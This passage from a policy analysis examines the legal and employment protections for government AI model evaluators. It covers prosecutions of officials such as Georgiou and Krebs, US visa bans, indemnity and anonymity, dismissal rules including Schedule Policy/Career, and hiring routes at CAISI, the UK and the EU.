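The longest-running case of personal legal exposure is that of Andreas Georgiou, who took over Greece's national statistical office, ELSTAT, in 2010, during the country's debt crisis. That November he sent corrected deficit and debt figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, without putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in September 2011, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case*.

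Andreas Georgiou, former president of Greece's statistics agency, ELSTAT, was accused of inflating the 2009 deficit, which people close to the New Democracy party blamed for deeper austerity. Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, counts three acquittals on that charge, the last in 2019. The EU has supported the figures throughout.

The charge about the missing vote did Georgiou more damage. Three judges unanimously acquitted him in December 2016, but another court retried and convicted him in 2017. Greece's supreme court upheld the conviction in June 2018, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021). He received a two-year suspended sentence. His defenders point out that he was following the European code of practice on statistical independence. A court also convicted him of "simple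 slander", which in Greece can consist of making true statements that harm someone's reputation.

The courts have since undone much of this. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial, and two months later the Greek supreme court annulled the slander decision (Amstat News, 2023). By August 2025 the supreme court had agreed to reopen the case about the missing vote and set proceedings for 19 September, according to the ISI (2025), the international body for statisticians. On 1 October Xafa wrote that the affair was "coming to an end".

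Georgiou's figures stood and he avoided prison, but he spent 14 years in the courts. Repeated acquittals on the main charge didn't help him much, because prosecutors could always bring another. The skipped vote is the detail most relevant to AI staff. It looked like a minor procedural step at the time, but skipping it gave prosecutors something to charge him with when they couldn't show that his numbers were wrong.

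### Chris Krebs

Chris Krebs ran CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in Trump's first term. Trump fired him in November 2020 after he called that year's election the "most secure in American history". On 9 April 2025, Trump signed a memorandum, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, which accused Krebs of abusive conduct in office and ordered agencies to revoke any security clearance he still held. It also told the Justice and Homeland Security departments to investigate his time in government, and suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where he then worked.

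Krebs left SentinelOne within about a week to fight the investigation the President had ordered, according to Axios' *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe* (2025). The government also removed him from Global Entry, which speeds approved travellers through US border checks. In NBC News' *Former aide who refuted Trump's false 2020 election claims*, officials said that being under investigation disqualified him from the program, but they wouldn't say what the investigation was about or which agency was leading it.

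In mid-2026, American Oversight's *Trump's Retaliation Against His Opponents* still listed Krebs among the people the Justice Department had investigated or indicted. There is no public sign that prosecutors have charged him or closed the case.

Election officials the memorandum didn't name worried that they might be next, Votebeat (2025) reported. AI evaluators who hope to return to industry have an additional reason to worry, because the action against SentinelOne suggests that hiring a disfavoured former official can hurt a company that needs government clearances.

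### Subpoenas and visa bans

Foreign officials have less to fear from an American investigation, but the United States can deny them entry. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreign officials responsible for "censorship" of speech in the United States. On 5 December the European Commission fined Musk's platform X about $140 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people, and on 23 December he barred five Europeans from the country.

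Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, was the only one of the five people targeted by US visa bans who had held public office. He had warned Musk in a 2024 letter about penalties under European law. The other four led private groups that study or oppose online abuse and disinformation, according to Reuters' *US targets former EU commissioner, activists with visa bans over alleged censorship* (2025). A month later, the two leaders of one of these groups, Germany's HateAid, said they still had no official explanation (Agence Europe's *NGOs hit by US sanctions criticise European Commission for inaction*, 2026).

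An association of technology researchers sued over the bans. Judge Boasberg, who had also ruled on Meta's objection to Khan, suspended the visa policy on 14 July 2026, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by punishing people for their views. His opinion in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) describes a diplomatic cable of December 2025 that widened the policy. The cable told consular officers to search skilled-worker visa applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles for jobs in fact-checking, compliance, or trust and safety. A foreign engineer who had once worked on an AI company's safety team could easily have matched those criteria.

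The ruling is less helpful to regulators. Boasberg did not decide whether any individual ban was lawful, and he wrote that he was not holding the government powerless when a foreign official uses sovereign authority to suppress protected speech in the United States. An engineer at the EU AI Office who helps build a case against an American company is closer to that category than a campaigner is. In July 2025 the State Department had already revoked the visas of Brazilian supreme court judges, and Reuters reported the next month that the US government was considering sanctions on officials responsible for the Digital Services Act. By late October 2026 the judge had partly granted a request to clarify his order, and the parties were still filing arguments, according to the *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* page of the Knight Institute, which represents the researchers.

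Legislators have also been collecting the names of researchers and officials. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied disinformation, arguing that its research was censorship. Under pressure from the inquiry and private lawsuits, the group lost its funding and leaders and wound down. In February 2026, the House Judiciary Committee published a 160-page report that named EU officials who had worked on digital rules. *New EU-US tensions over European digital rules* (Bonini, 2026) called it a "proscription list". The committee had obtained much of the material, including thousands of emails, from technology companies.

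The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, will lead the House Republicans in the next Congress. In *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?*, Jahangir and Jackson (2026) ask whether his campaign will end. Even if it does, those names can no longer be kept secret.

### Lawyers, indemnity and ethics rulings

An American evaluator is fairly safe if a company sues her for defamation. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the Attorney General can certify that she was doing her job, and the United States then replaces her as the defendant. The claim normally fails because the government hasn't agreed to let people sue it for defamation. The act doesn't cover claims that she personally violated someone's constitutional rights. The Justice Department can give her a lawyer for those claims and for congressional subpoenas, and it can pay a judgment against her, but it does either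 only if it considers this to be in the interest of the United States. It generally won't defend her against a federal prosecution.

This protection depends on the Attorney General, who was also among those receiving Trump's orders about Krebs. It works tolerably well against companies and private litigants but very badly against the administration. Private insurance would partly fill the gap, because the insurer pays for the lawyer. Federal agencies must already reimburse managers and supervisors for up to half the cost of liability insurance, but most evaluators are neither. Extending the reimbursement to them would cost little. The policy would also have to cover claims made after evaluators leave, since Trump's orders about Krebs came after he had left government.

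EU staff have a stronger claim to protection, although the Commission can't make the United States issue them visas. A protocol to the EU treaties gives them immunity from legal proceedings in member states for their official acts, and Article 24 of their staff rules obliges the EU to assist them against threats, insults and defamation. The Commission invoked that article after the House report, saying this could lead to legal and financial assistance. In May 2026 it was also considering a data-protection complaint over the companies' disclosure of staff details (Agence Europe's *European Commission considers possible complaint regarding disclosure of its staff's personal data*).

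Staff who receive threats of violence need more practical help, such as someone to assess the threats, deal with the police and get their home address taken off the internet. The Commission has told affected staff how to get support and says it gives tailored assistance to those enforcing the Digital Services Act. Cummings would have needed such help whether or not she should have sold her Veoneer shares, and an agency can offer it at once, without first deciding whether the critics have a point.

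Getting an ethics ruling early may be the most useful defence against claims of bias. Federal ethics regulations bar an agency from disciplining an employee for following its ethics official's advice in good faith, provided she disclosed all the relevant facts. Prosecutors also take such reliance into account, though it doesn't guarantee immunity. An evaluator who gets written advice in her first week can therefore cite it if a company later complains.

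CAISI's staff rely for conflict-of-interest advice on the Commerce Department's ethics lawyers, who work under its general counsel, a political appointee. An official outside that chain, perhaps at the Office of Government Ethics, would have less reason to find a conflict to please political leaders, or to overlook one because the team was short-staffed. The Khan case suggests that the adviser should hold no shares in the companies concerned, and should give a clear ruling rather than a recommendation the employee may ignore.

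### The case for and against anonymity

Agencies can also withhold staff names, most simply by publishing reports under the institution's name. This makes the agency answerable for the findings and gives online harassers no obvious person to target. It works less well in a team as small as CAISI's, and it deprives researchers of credit they may need for their next job.

In April 2023 the European Commission removed the contact details of all staff below head of unit from its public directory. It said that outside interests were putting growing pressure on staff, and that speaking for the Commission was the job of managers. It gave officials working on gas purchases, sanctions and trade negotiations as examples of people who had been easy to find and contact.

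After the European Commission removed officials' contact details, a group representing civil society organisations complained that well-funded lobbyists would still find the right official while small charities would not. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's decision to remove the contact details* (2024) criticised how the Commission had handled the removal. The Commission provided no evidence of undue influence when the Ombudsman asked for it, and did not explain whether it had considered a narrower measure, such as hiding only the names of people working on sensitive files. It refused to reconsider, and the Ombudsman expressed regret and closed the case.

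The 2026 House report makes the Commission's fears look more reasonable than they did in 2024. It also shows a weakness in the remedy, because much of the report's information came from companies that had corresponded with the officials. Even if an agency edits its own directory, the companies it supervises still have its emails, and a foreign legislature can demand them. The same would be true of an AI evaluator who discusses test results with a developer.

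When AI evaluators are anonymous, outsiders can't notice that the person who cleared a model used to help build it. A journalist couldn't have found Cummings's seat on the Veoneer board without knowing her name. Anonymity also makes it easier for a department to move someone off a project unnoticed, because outsiders never knew that person was working on it.

An agency could reduce that drawback by naming the managers who approve each report and withholding the names of junior staff. The ethics official would keep a full list of evaluators and their interests, which auditors could inspect and the legislature could see in confidence. Each report could also state how many of its evaluators had worked for the developer, how recently, and whether anyone had recused themselves. Readers would have to trust the ethics official's list, which is another reason that official should not report to the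 evaluators' managers.

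## Dismissal protections for career staff

An evaluator with a clean ethics record can still lose her job if her department doesn't have to give a reason for firing her. American departments normally must give one, and an outside board can overrule them. In 2026 the Trump administration ended that requirement for about 8,000 career employees. It has also argued in court that the Constitution lets it ignore the requirement for others.

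### How an agency removes a tenured employee

Two chapters of the federal personnel code govern dismissals (Congressional Research Service, *Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). Agencies mainly use chapter 75 for misconduct and chapter 43 for unacceptable performance. Both protect employees who have completed a qualifying period, usually one or two years.

Chapter 75 allows removal "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", wording that dates from a 1912 law. In a misconduct case, the agency must show that the employee did something wrong and that the misconduct bears on her work or the agency's. It must normally give her at least 30 days' written notice with specific reasons, and at least seven days to reply. She may submit evidence and have a lawyer represent her. An official then considers her reply and issues a written decision.

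A career employee who is fired has 30 days to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), where an administrative judge hears the case. The agency must prove its charges by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. It must also show that removal is a reasonable penalty. Since *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981), the board has judged this by weighing a dozen factors, such as the employee's record and the penalties others received for the same offence. The judge can reduce a removal to a lesser penalty, such as a suspension.

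Either side can ask the board's three members to review the judge's ruling, and the employee can then go to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. If she wins, she normally gets her job back with lost pay and interest, and she is often reimbursed for her legal costs.

To dismiss an employee for poor performance under chapter 43, an agency must tell her which standard she is failing and give her a fair chance to improve, often a month or more. In return, the agency needs only substantial evidence, which means enough for a reasonable person to accept its conclusion even if others would disagree, and the board can't substitute a lighter penalty.

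An evaluator who invents a test result has committed misconduct. If her software keeps cutting models off too early, she has performed poorly and should get a chance to fix it. A competent but unwelcome report is neither misconduct nor poor performance, so a manager who wants to punish her for it has to find some other fault and defend it before a judge. Removal for poor performance under Chapter 43 is probably the greater risk to her, even with the improvement period, because reasonable people often disagree about whether an evaluation was good enough.

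### Layoffs and a weakened appeals board

An agency does not have to show fault to lay off staff. Agencies traditionally rank staff for layoffs by type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance ratings. The Department of Commerce's layoff handbook (2025) applies these rules to NIST's staff, even though NIST has its own pay system.

The ranking protects employees only if there are others to rank them against. Agencies group posts whose holders could easily swap jobs, and rank employees within each group. A group in a large office might contain 40 budget analysts. At CAISI, the one person who tests models for help with biological weapons might be alone in her group. If she is, and the department abolishes her post, she loses her job unless she has the right to displace someone in a different one. She can argue that the reorganisation was a pretext, but a department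 can nearly always point to a real saving.

Agencies have shrunk the scientific workforce without new dismissal powers. Federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, all before Trump had moved anyone into the new job category, according to an estimate by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service cited in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026). Unions can sometimes stop or reverse layoffs, but slowly. They sued over the layoffs that agencies announced during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, and Law360's *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit* reported a settlement in principle only in September 2026.

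Appeal rights also depend on the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) having at least two of its three members, the minimum it needs to decide a case. It had too few from January 2017 to March 2022, and more than 3,500 cases accumulated. Administrative judges kept issuing initial rulings, but a case stopped if either side asked the full board to review it. The board again lacked enough members for much of 2025, after Trump dismissed member Cathy Harris.

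Harris challenged her dismissal and lost. The Supreme Court refused to hear her case in mid-2026, a day after *Trump v. Slaughter* confirmed the President's power to dismiss members of independent agencies (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). The President can therefore dismiss board members who rule against the administration. They may still decide cases honestly, but an employee who appeals a politically sensitive dismissal now has good reason to doubt that they will.

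### Schedule Policy/Career

Trump created the new job category in October 2020 as Schedule F. Joe Biden revoked it, and Trump revived it as Schedule Policy/Career on his first day back in office. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the government's personnel rules, published the final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), on 6 February. It took effect on 9 March.

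Schedule Policy/Career relies on an exception that Congress wrote into chapter 75, whose protections don't cover posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Presidents have long used this exception for political appointees, who expect to leave with the administration that hired them. The schedule applies it to career staff who would normally stay.

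OPM calls such posts "policy-influencing" for short, but its rule doesn't define the full phrase. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration's instructions to agencies cover people who work with non-public drafts of regulations or guidance, even if they only view or circulate them. On that reading, the category could include an evaluator who comments on NIST's draft about measuring uplift, even though she doesn't decide policy.

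Staff in the new schedule lose the right to notice and reply, and the chance to improve. They can't appeal to the MSPB against dismissal or against the decision to move their post into the schedule. OPM's *Questions and Answers on Schedule Policy/Career Final Regulations* (2026) says agencies should not set up their own procedures requiring advance notice.

Retaliation remains forbidden, and OPM has also banned loyalty tests and political discrimination. An employee can ordinarily take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an agency outside her department that investigates banned personnel practices. But the law that gives OSC this role excludes policy-influencing posts, so the employing department now handles these complaints under its own rules. If the Secretary's office orders a dismissal, an official who works for the Secretary investigates the complaint.

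### Who the June 2026 order covers

Only the President can place posts in Schedule Policy/Career. On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (White House, 2026), with a 229-page list of posts attached. The people in those posts became Schedule Policy/Career employees that day, and departments had a week to tell them, according to a memo by OPM director Scott Kupor, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026). With the memo, Kupor circulated new documents for personnel offices, including a sample termination notice.

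The order covered about 8,000 employees in over 4,800 positions, far fewer than the 50,000 employees OPM had expected. Kupor said 97 per cent of the positions were at or above GS-15, the highest grade on the general federal pay scale. Nick Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, built a dataset from the list and found that most of the positions were for managers, policy and budget analysts, lawyers and personnel specialists (*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). The number of positions listed, relative to the size of the workforce, varied widely between agencies. The President's budget office listed 137 positions in a workforce of 518, while the Agriculture Department listed 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000.

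For NIST, the list contains four numbered job descriptions, all for policy advisers, two of them supervisory. None are for scientists, engineers or evaluators, and the list does not mention CAISI. Several people can share a job description, so the number of NIST staff affected isn't public, and it isn't known whether any of them work for CAISI. Elsewhere in the Commerce Department, the list includes many export policy analysts at the bureau that runs export controls, the kind of measure Commerce imposed on Anthropic's models in June.

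The evaluators therefore kept their protection in this round, but they can't count on keeping it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention moved epidemiologists, health scientists and physicians into the schedule, so a scientific job title doesn't guarantee exclusion. OPM wants departments to review their posts at least once a year and propose additions. Departments don't need new approval to hire more people under a job description already in the schedule, provided the duties are the same. A department that wanted weaker protection for new CAISI staff could try hiring them as "senior policy advisors", though anyone who mainly ran tests would have grounds to say the description was false.

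Bednar suspects that the administration started with a small group of mostly senior people because that group is the easiest to defend in court. If judges accept it, the administration could add others later. This is speculation about motive, but OPM's earlier figure of 50,000 makes it plausible.

### One dismissal under two sets of rules

Suppose a senior evaluator at CAISI, with six years in government, reports that an American company's new model can plan a cyberattack with little human help. The company complains to the Commerce Department, which then wants to fire her. Her manager searches her files and finds that she emailed a draft to a colleague at the Energy Department two days before she had permission to share it.

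If she has ordinary tenure, the manager proposes on 1 April to remove her for breaking the rule on drafts. She sees the evidence and replies two weeks later that three colleagues did the same thing last year and got a reminder. A more senior official removes her anyway in early May, and she appeals.

At the hearing, the department easily proves that she sent the email but has more trouble justifying the penalty. Her lawyer has obtained internal messages and questions the manager under oath about the three colleagues. The judge cuts the removal to a five-day suspension, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone was angry about her report. The department has to take her back and repay most of her lost salary. By then it is autumn, someone else has tested the company's next model, and the department can still ask the full board to reverse the ruling.

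Now suppose Trump had added her post to Schedule Policy/Career in January. On 1 April her manager hands her a letter that ends her employment that afternoon. The letter might cite the email or only a loss of confidence. The June order also denies severance pay to anyone in the schedule whose dismissal notice cites misconduct or poor performance. If the letter cites the email, she probably gets no severance, and she can't ask the MSPB to decide whether the charge was fair.

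She can complain of retaliation under Commerce's internal rules, and the department itself will decide the complaint. A federal court would hear a discrimination claim, but her case has nothing to do with her race, sex or age. She might also try a First Amendment claim. However, the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, and writing the report was her job. She would have a better case if the department had objected to her politics, but she would have to prove that motive herself, probably without the internal messages that helped her in the other version.

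### The case for political control, and the replies

The administration argues that a President must rely on career staff to carry out hundreds of thousands of statutory provisions, so voters' choice of President counts for less if those staff can quietly obstruct a policy and keep their jobs. OPM says the schedule will let agencies quickly remove people who perform badly, commit misconduct or intentionally subvert presidential directives.

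This is a serious argument, and it applies to AI testing. Lutnick's task list of June 2025 put foreign systems among CAISI's priorities. Suppose an evaluator neglected the tests of Chinese models because she thought American ones were more dangerous. Even if she were right about the danger, nobody elected her to set the centre's priorities.

The administration also has evidence that removal is difficult. Only about two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter believe they could remove a serious underperformer. The Department of Health and Human Services, with about 90,000 employees, removed five tenured staff for poor performance in the 2022 fiscal year, four in 2023 and seven in 2024. Those figures exclude dismissals for misconduct and people who resigned because they expected to be removed, but a department that size surely had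 more than seven people who couldn't do their jobs.

However, this evidence is a better argument for speeding up the procedure for everyone than for removing it for a few. There is no obvious reason why policy staff would perform worse than payroll staff or nurses. Under the existing rules, the department in the example above could also discipline the evaluator who neglected her Chinese tests. It would have to show that she had received the instruction and ignored it, which seems a reasonable requirement.

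OPM also argues from history that Schedule Policy/Career shouldn't bring back patronage. The reformers behind the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced hiring by competitive examination, deliberately left managers free to dismiss staff. They saw little danger in this because a politician who fired an official still couldn't give the job to a supporter. Schedule Policy/Career keeps merit hiring, so the same limit would apply. This reasoning is sound for patronage but not for retaliation, because someone who wants to suppress a finding about a model only needs to remove the evaluator, even if the job then stays vacant.

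The first legal reply concerns due process. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a public employee with a legal right to keep her job must get notice and a chance to respond before losing it. Bednar argues that moving tenured staff into the schedule takes away that right, a form of property, without a hearing. The Congressional Research Service is more doubtful about staff dismissed after the transfer, because they may have no such right left if the transfer was lawful. The argument is therefore strongest for people who already had tenure in June, and weak for anyone who accepts a job in the schedule knowing its terms.

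One reply, based on expertise, is that Presidents get more done with a protected workforce. Fisk, Rosenblum and Shaw (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Scholars*, argue that the Presidents who introduced civil service protections did so to strengthen the executive, and that the reforms measurably increased the government's capacity to act. Losing these protections could also make AI staff less candid. Everett Kelley, the head of the largest federal employees' union, predicted that people who used to report waste and fraud would be too afraid to speak. The June order also creates a separate bonus pool for staff in the schedule. An evaluator whose superiors control both her bonus and her dismissal has an unusually strong incentive to write reports they like.

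The third dispute is about what Congress meant. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress wrote the policy exception specifically for political appointees. Under Biden, OPM adopted that reading in a 2024 regulation. The current OPM replies that the office had never read the exception that way before 2024, and that the words have their plain English meaning.

The exception doesn't mention political appointees, which supports the administration's reading. But applying it to everyone who handles a draft policy could remove much of the protection Congress gave career staff. Courts will probably decide the question without deferring to OPM, since the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It is less clear whether that ruling applies to a reading in a presidential order. A court could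 also uphold the schedule for senior policy advisers but reject it for staff who measure what AI models can do.

OPM received 40,500 comments on its proposal, and 94 per cent opposed it. That figure doesn't measure public opinion, because most people who write to OPM about personnel rules are affected by them. The comments may still matter in court, since agencies have to respond seriously to significant objections and Bednar says OPM ignored or misrepresented many of them. Unions and other groups have filed several lawsuits against the schedule. At least one was still undecided in late October, when Justice Connection's *OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees' Constitutional Rights* (2026) announced a brief supporting the challengers.

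### Whether the Constitution permits such firings anyway

The administration also makes a broader claim, that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the President, allows it to dismiss career staff without following chapter 75. The Justice Department has dismissed career staff on that basis who were never in Schedule Policy/Career. According to Government Executive (2026), the department began firing people within hours of Trump's inauguration. If the claim is right, Congress can't repair the protections by passing a better statute.

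The best-known case is Maurene Comey's. She was a federal prosecutor in New York for nearly ten years, and Bednar (2026) recounts in *Can the Attorney General Remove Assistant U.S. Attorneys at Will?* that she was rated "outstanding" in every annual review from 2019 to 2024. On 16 July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed her by email, citing only Article II "and the laws of the United States". She alleged that she was dismissed because she is the daughter of James Comey, a former FBI director and longstanding opponent of Trump.

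The government first argued that Comey had to take her complaint to the MSPB. Judge Jesse Furman disagreed in April 2026. He reasoned that Congress had not meant the board to decide a case like hers, in which the department had relied on the Constitution rather than the civil service law. The ruling spared her a board with thousands of pending cases, as NOTUS noted. Agencies can probably close this route by citing the civil service law in their dismissal letters, but they would then have to defend an actual reason for the dismissal before the MSPB.

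On 26 October, Furman (2026) held in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that Comey's dismissal violated the civil service law, which allows the Attorney General to remove prosecutors only for cause and after notice and a chance to reply. He also rejected the department's constitutional defence. Prosecutors are "inferior officers", the constitutional rank above ordinary employees, and the Supreme Court has long accepted that Congress may generally restrict the removal of such officers. The department argued that this principle no longer held after recent decisions. Furman replied that a lower court couldn't accept that argument, and that it was wrong in any case.

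He awarded Comey back pay and reinstatement on paper, but only up to 20 December 2025, the date he inferred she had taken another job. Like the evaluator with ordinary tenure, she won without having to prove why the government had fired her. But the ruling came 15 months after the email. Many AI evaluators could find a well-paid industry job within weeks, so a department that loses in court may still have got rid of them for good.

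Michael Nachmanoff, a federal judge in Virginia, reached a similar result in the case of Mary Comans, former chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency. According to Lawfare, he found that the limits on removing an inferior officer clearly do not prevent the President from doing his constitutional duty. He relied on *United States v. Perkins* (1886), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on dismissing a naval engineer. The administration says that the Court narrowed *Perkins* in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) to inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. That reading would threaten the protections of senior executives like Comans, but not those of AI evaluators if courts treat them as employees rather than officers.

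Chuzi (2026) argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that the Comey and Comans rulings matter to other career staff who received similar dismissal letters. He is a lawyer who represents such employees, so he has an interest in a broad reading of the rulings. Neither ruling binds other courts, and the Justice Department plans to appeal in Comey's case, according to *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026), published by The Dispute Index, a little-known site.

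In February 2025 the Justice Department dismissed two career immigration judges, Jackler and Jaroch, without giving a reason. According to Ricketts (2026), in *Quick Take*, the evidence suggests that the department had mistaken them for probationary staff. They appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which Congress created to protect career staff. The board sided with the department, holding that the judges were inferior officers whom the Constitution allows the President to remove at will.

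In June 2026 the Federal Circuit agreed to hear the immigration judges' appeal with all its active members sitting together, as Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge* reported. The court very rarely does this before a panel of three has ruled. It set the argument for 10 December. *Brief of Professor Nicholas R. Bednar and Professor Amy J. Wildermuth* (2026) warns that the board's test would end protection for thousands of employees. According to the Office of Senator Van Hollen, members of Congress who support the judges argue that *Slaughter* doesn't settle the matter, because it was about principal officers and immigration judges are inferior officers at most.

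Another case, *Rogoff v. Trump*, is advancing quickly in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Ricketts fears that it could reach the Supreme Court first and produce a worse result for career staff. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* that a trial judge allowed another immigration judge to challenge their dismissal in early December.

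An evaluator could keep her protection even if the immigration judges lose, because they decide cases and she only reports results. She would be more likely to lose it if the Supreme Court held that the President may remove anyone who exercises executive power, whatever their rank, but none of these cases requires such a broad ruling.

### Permanent staff in the UK and the EU

Permanent British civil servants have much the same protection against dismissal as other British workers. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer needs a fair reason, such as conduct, capability or redundancy, and must follow a fair procedure. Senior officials and managers, not ministers, normally handle discipline. Employees need two years' service before they can claim unfair dismissal, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. This waiting period does not apply to an employee who claims she was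 dismissed for her political opinions or affiliation, so a new evaluator at the UK's AI Security Institute could bring such a claim in her first week.

A dismissed British civil servant would have a weaker remedy than an American has under chapter 75. An employment tribunal asks whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed her, not whether the tribunal itself would have. It can order the government to take her back but rarely does, and a department that refuses can pay extra compensation instead. Her main advantage is that British ministers can't claim a constitutional power to dismiss civil servants in defiance of an Act of Parliament.

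Permanent EU officials are the hardest to remove. To dismiss one for incompetence, the Commission generally needs five consecutive unsatisfactory annual reports, and it must demote the official after the third. For serious misconduct, a disciplinary board hears the official and gives a reasoned opinion before the Commission decides. A dismissed official can file an internal complaint and go to the EU's General Court, which can annul the dismissal. But the Commission can retire directors and directors-general "in the interests of the service" without proving fault. The head of the EU AI Office is probably in that group. Many of the Office's technical staff work on contracts, with weaker protection than permanent officials have.

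## Hiring routes and the protection each one gives

Dismissal rules protect an evaluator only if she has the kind of job they cover, and many AI evaluators don't. Governments compete for a small number of experts against companies that can make an offer within days and pay several times as much. The quickest ways to hire these experts often put them in temporary jobs, or have them work for the government without being its employees. Someone who accepts a two-year post can start sooner, but her department can remove her without firing her by waiting for her contract to run out.

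### The American routes

In an ordinary competitive appointment, a US agency advertises a job, rates and ranks the applicants, gives preference to military veterans and chooses from the top of the list. The process takes about 100 days on average and usually leads to a permanent job. Direct hire skips the ranking. Excepted appointments fill jobs that Congress, the President or OPM has taken out of the competitive system. A term appointment has an end date. Special scientific pay systems mainly change how an agency pays people, so agencies can combine them with other routes.

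Agencies can also use people they don't employ. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets them borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits, but not from AI companies. The university normally keeps the person on its payroll, and the agency repays some or all of the cost. Fellows receive a stipend from a sponsor or the agency, and contractors work for a company that sells services to the government.

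The table gives typical terms in 2026, when the ordinary federal pay scale has a maximum of $197,200. It leaves out political and policy-influencing posts, whose holders can lose their jobs at any time.

| Route | Speed | Pay ceiling | Length | Probation | Appeal rights | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive appointment | About 100 days | $197,200 | Indefinite | Usually one year | Full after probation | Agency, for cause |
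| Direct hire | Often weeks | $197,200 | Indefinite or fixed | Usually one year | Depend on the appointment, not on direct hire | Agency, for cause |
| Excepted appointment | Often weeks | $197,200, or more under some statutes | Indefinite or fixed | One year for veterans with preference, two for most others | Usually full afterwards, almost none before | Agency, for cause after the trial period |
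| Term appointment | Depends on how the agency recruits | $197,200 | Usually one to four years | One year | Full after a year, but none when the term ends | Agency, for cause or by letting the term end |
| NIST's scientific pay system | Weeks with direct hire | $197,200 plus bonuses | Indefinite or fixed | One year in CAISI's adverts, up to three for some scientists | Depend on the appointment | Agency, under the rules for that appointment |
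| University loan | Weeks to months | Whatever the university pays | Two years, extendable to four | None | None | Agency or university, usually with 30 days' notice |
| Fellowship | Often one intake a year | Stipend | Usually one or two years | Varies | Usually none | Sponsor or agency |
| Contractor | Days or weeks once a contract exists | Set by the company | Length of the contract | None | None | Company, or agency by changing the contract |

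Contractors and staff on loan from universities can be paid more than the federal pay ceiling allows, but they have the least protection. If an agency objects to a contractor's report on a model, an official can ask her company to put someone else on the project. The company may agree in order to keep the contract, and she would have no government personnel decision to appeal.

Direct hire provides more job security than its reputation suggests. Congress allows it where an agency faces a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. It changes how the agency chooses someone, but the new employee's tenure depends on the job. If NIST uses direct hire to fill a permanent post, the new scientist has the same protection after probation as a colleague hired through full competition.

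Direct hire weakens one safeguard. OPM's defence of Schedule Policy/Career relies on merit hiring to stop politicians from replacing dismissed staff with their friends, but a manager using direct hire can take any qualified applicant. A department that wanted friendlier evaluators would therefore find it easier to recruit them.

### CAISI's jobs

Congress gave NIST its own personnel system as an experiment under a law for the 1987 budget year, and the system became permanent in 1996, according to NIST. NIST's *Before You Apply* explains that the institute sorts its jobs into four career paths and a few broad pay bands. Most agencies use 15 grades instead. Annual appraisals at NIST influence pay rises and bonuses. Nextgov's *NIST Looks to Speed Hiring* (2011) mentions an OPM review that found the system helped NIST recruit and keep talent.

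The same flexibility gives managers a mild way to punish an evaluator. A mediocre rating can cost her money, and she would struggle to prove it was retaliation. NIST's rules have also allowed up to three years of probation for some scientists and engineers. Research can take that long to judge, but scientists may also be easy to remove throughout that time.

CAISI recruits heavily through direct hire, which NIST began testing for its more senior scientists and engineers in 2011. In a notice for technical staff on its Frontier Assessment team, CAISI cited a severe shortage of candidates and said it wouldn't rate or rank applicants. CAISI could extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition, which suggests a term appointment. It offered the same terms for a cyber specialist job that requires applicants to already hold a top-secret clearance. Both jobs are outside the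 union bargaining unit, so the people hired can't rely on a union grievance procedure.

The time limits predate the current administration. NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025), which opened four days before Trump's inauguration, also advertised a temporary post filled by direct hire, in this case supervising AI specialists. It doesn't name the AI Safety Institute, but the job was in Washington or San Francisco, where CAISI now bases its researchers. The insecurity of these jobs probably stems from the need to hire quickly, not a plan to make evaluators easier to remove.

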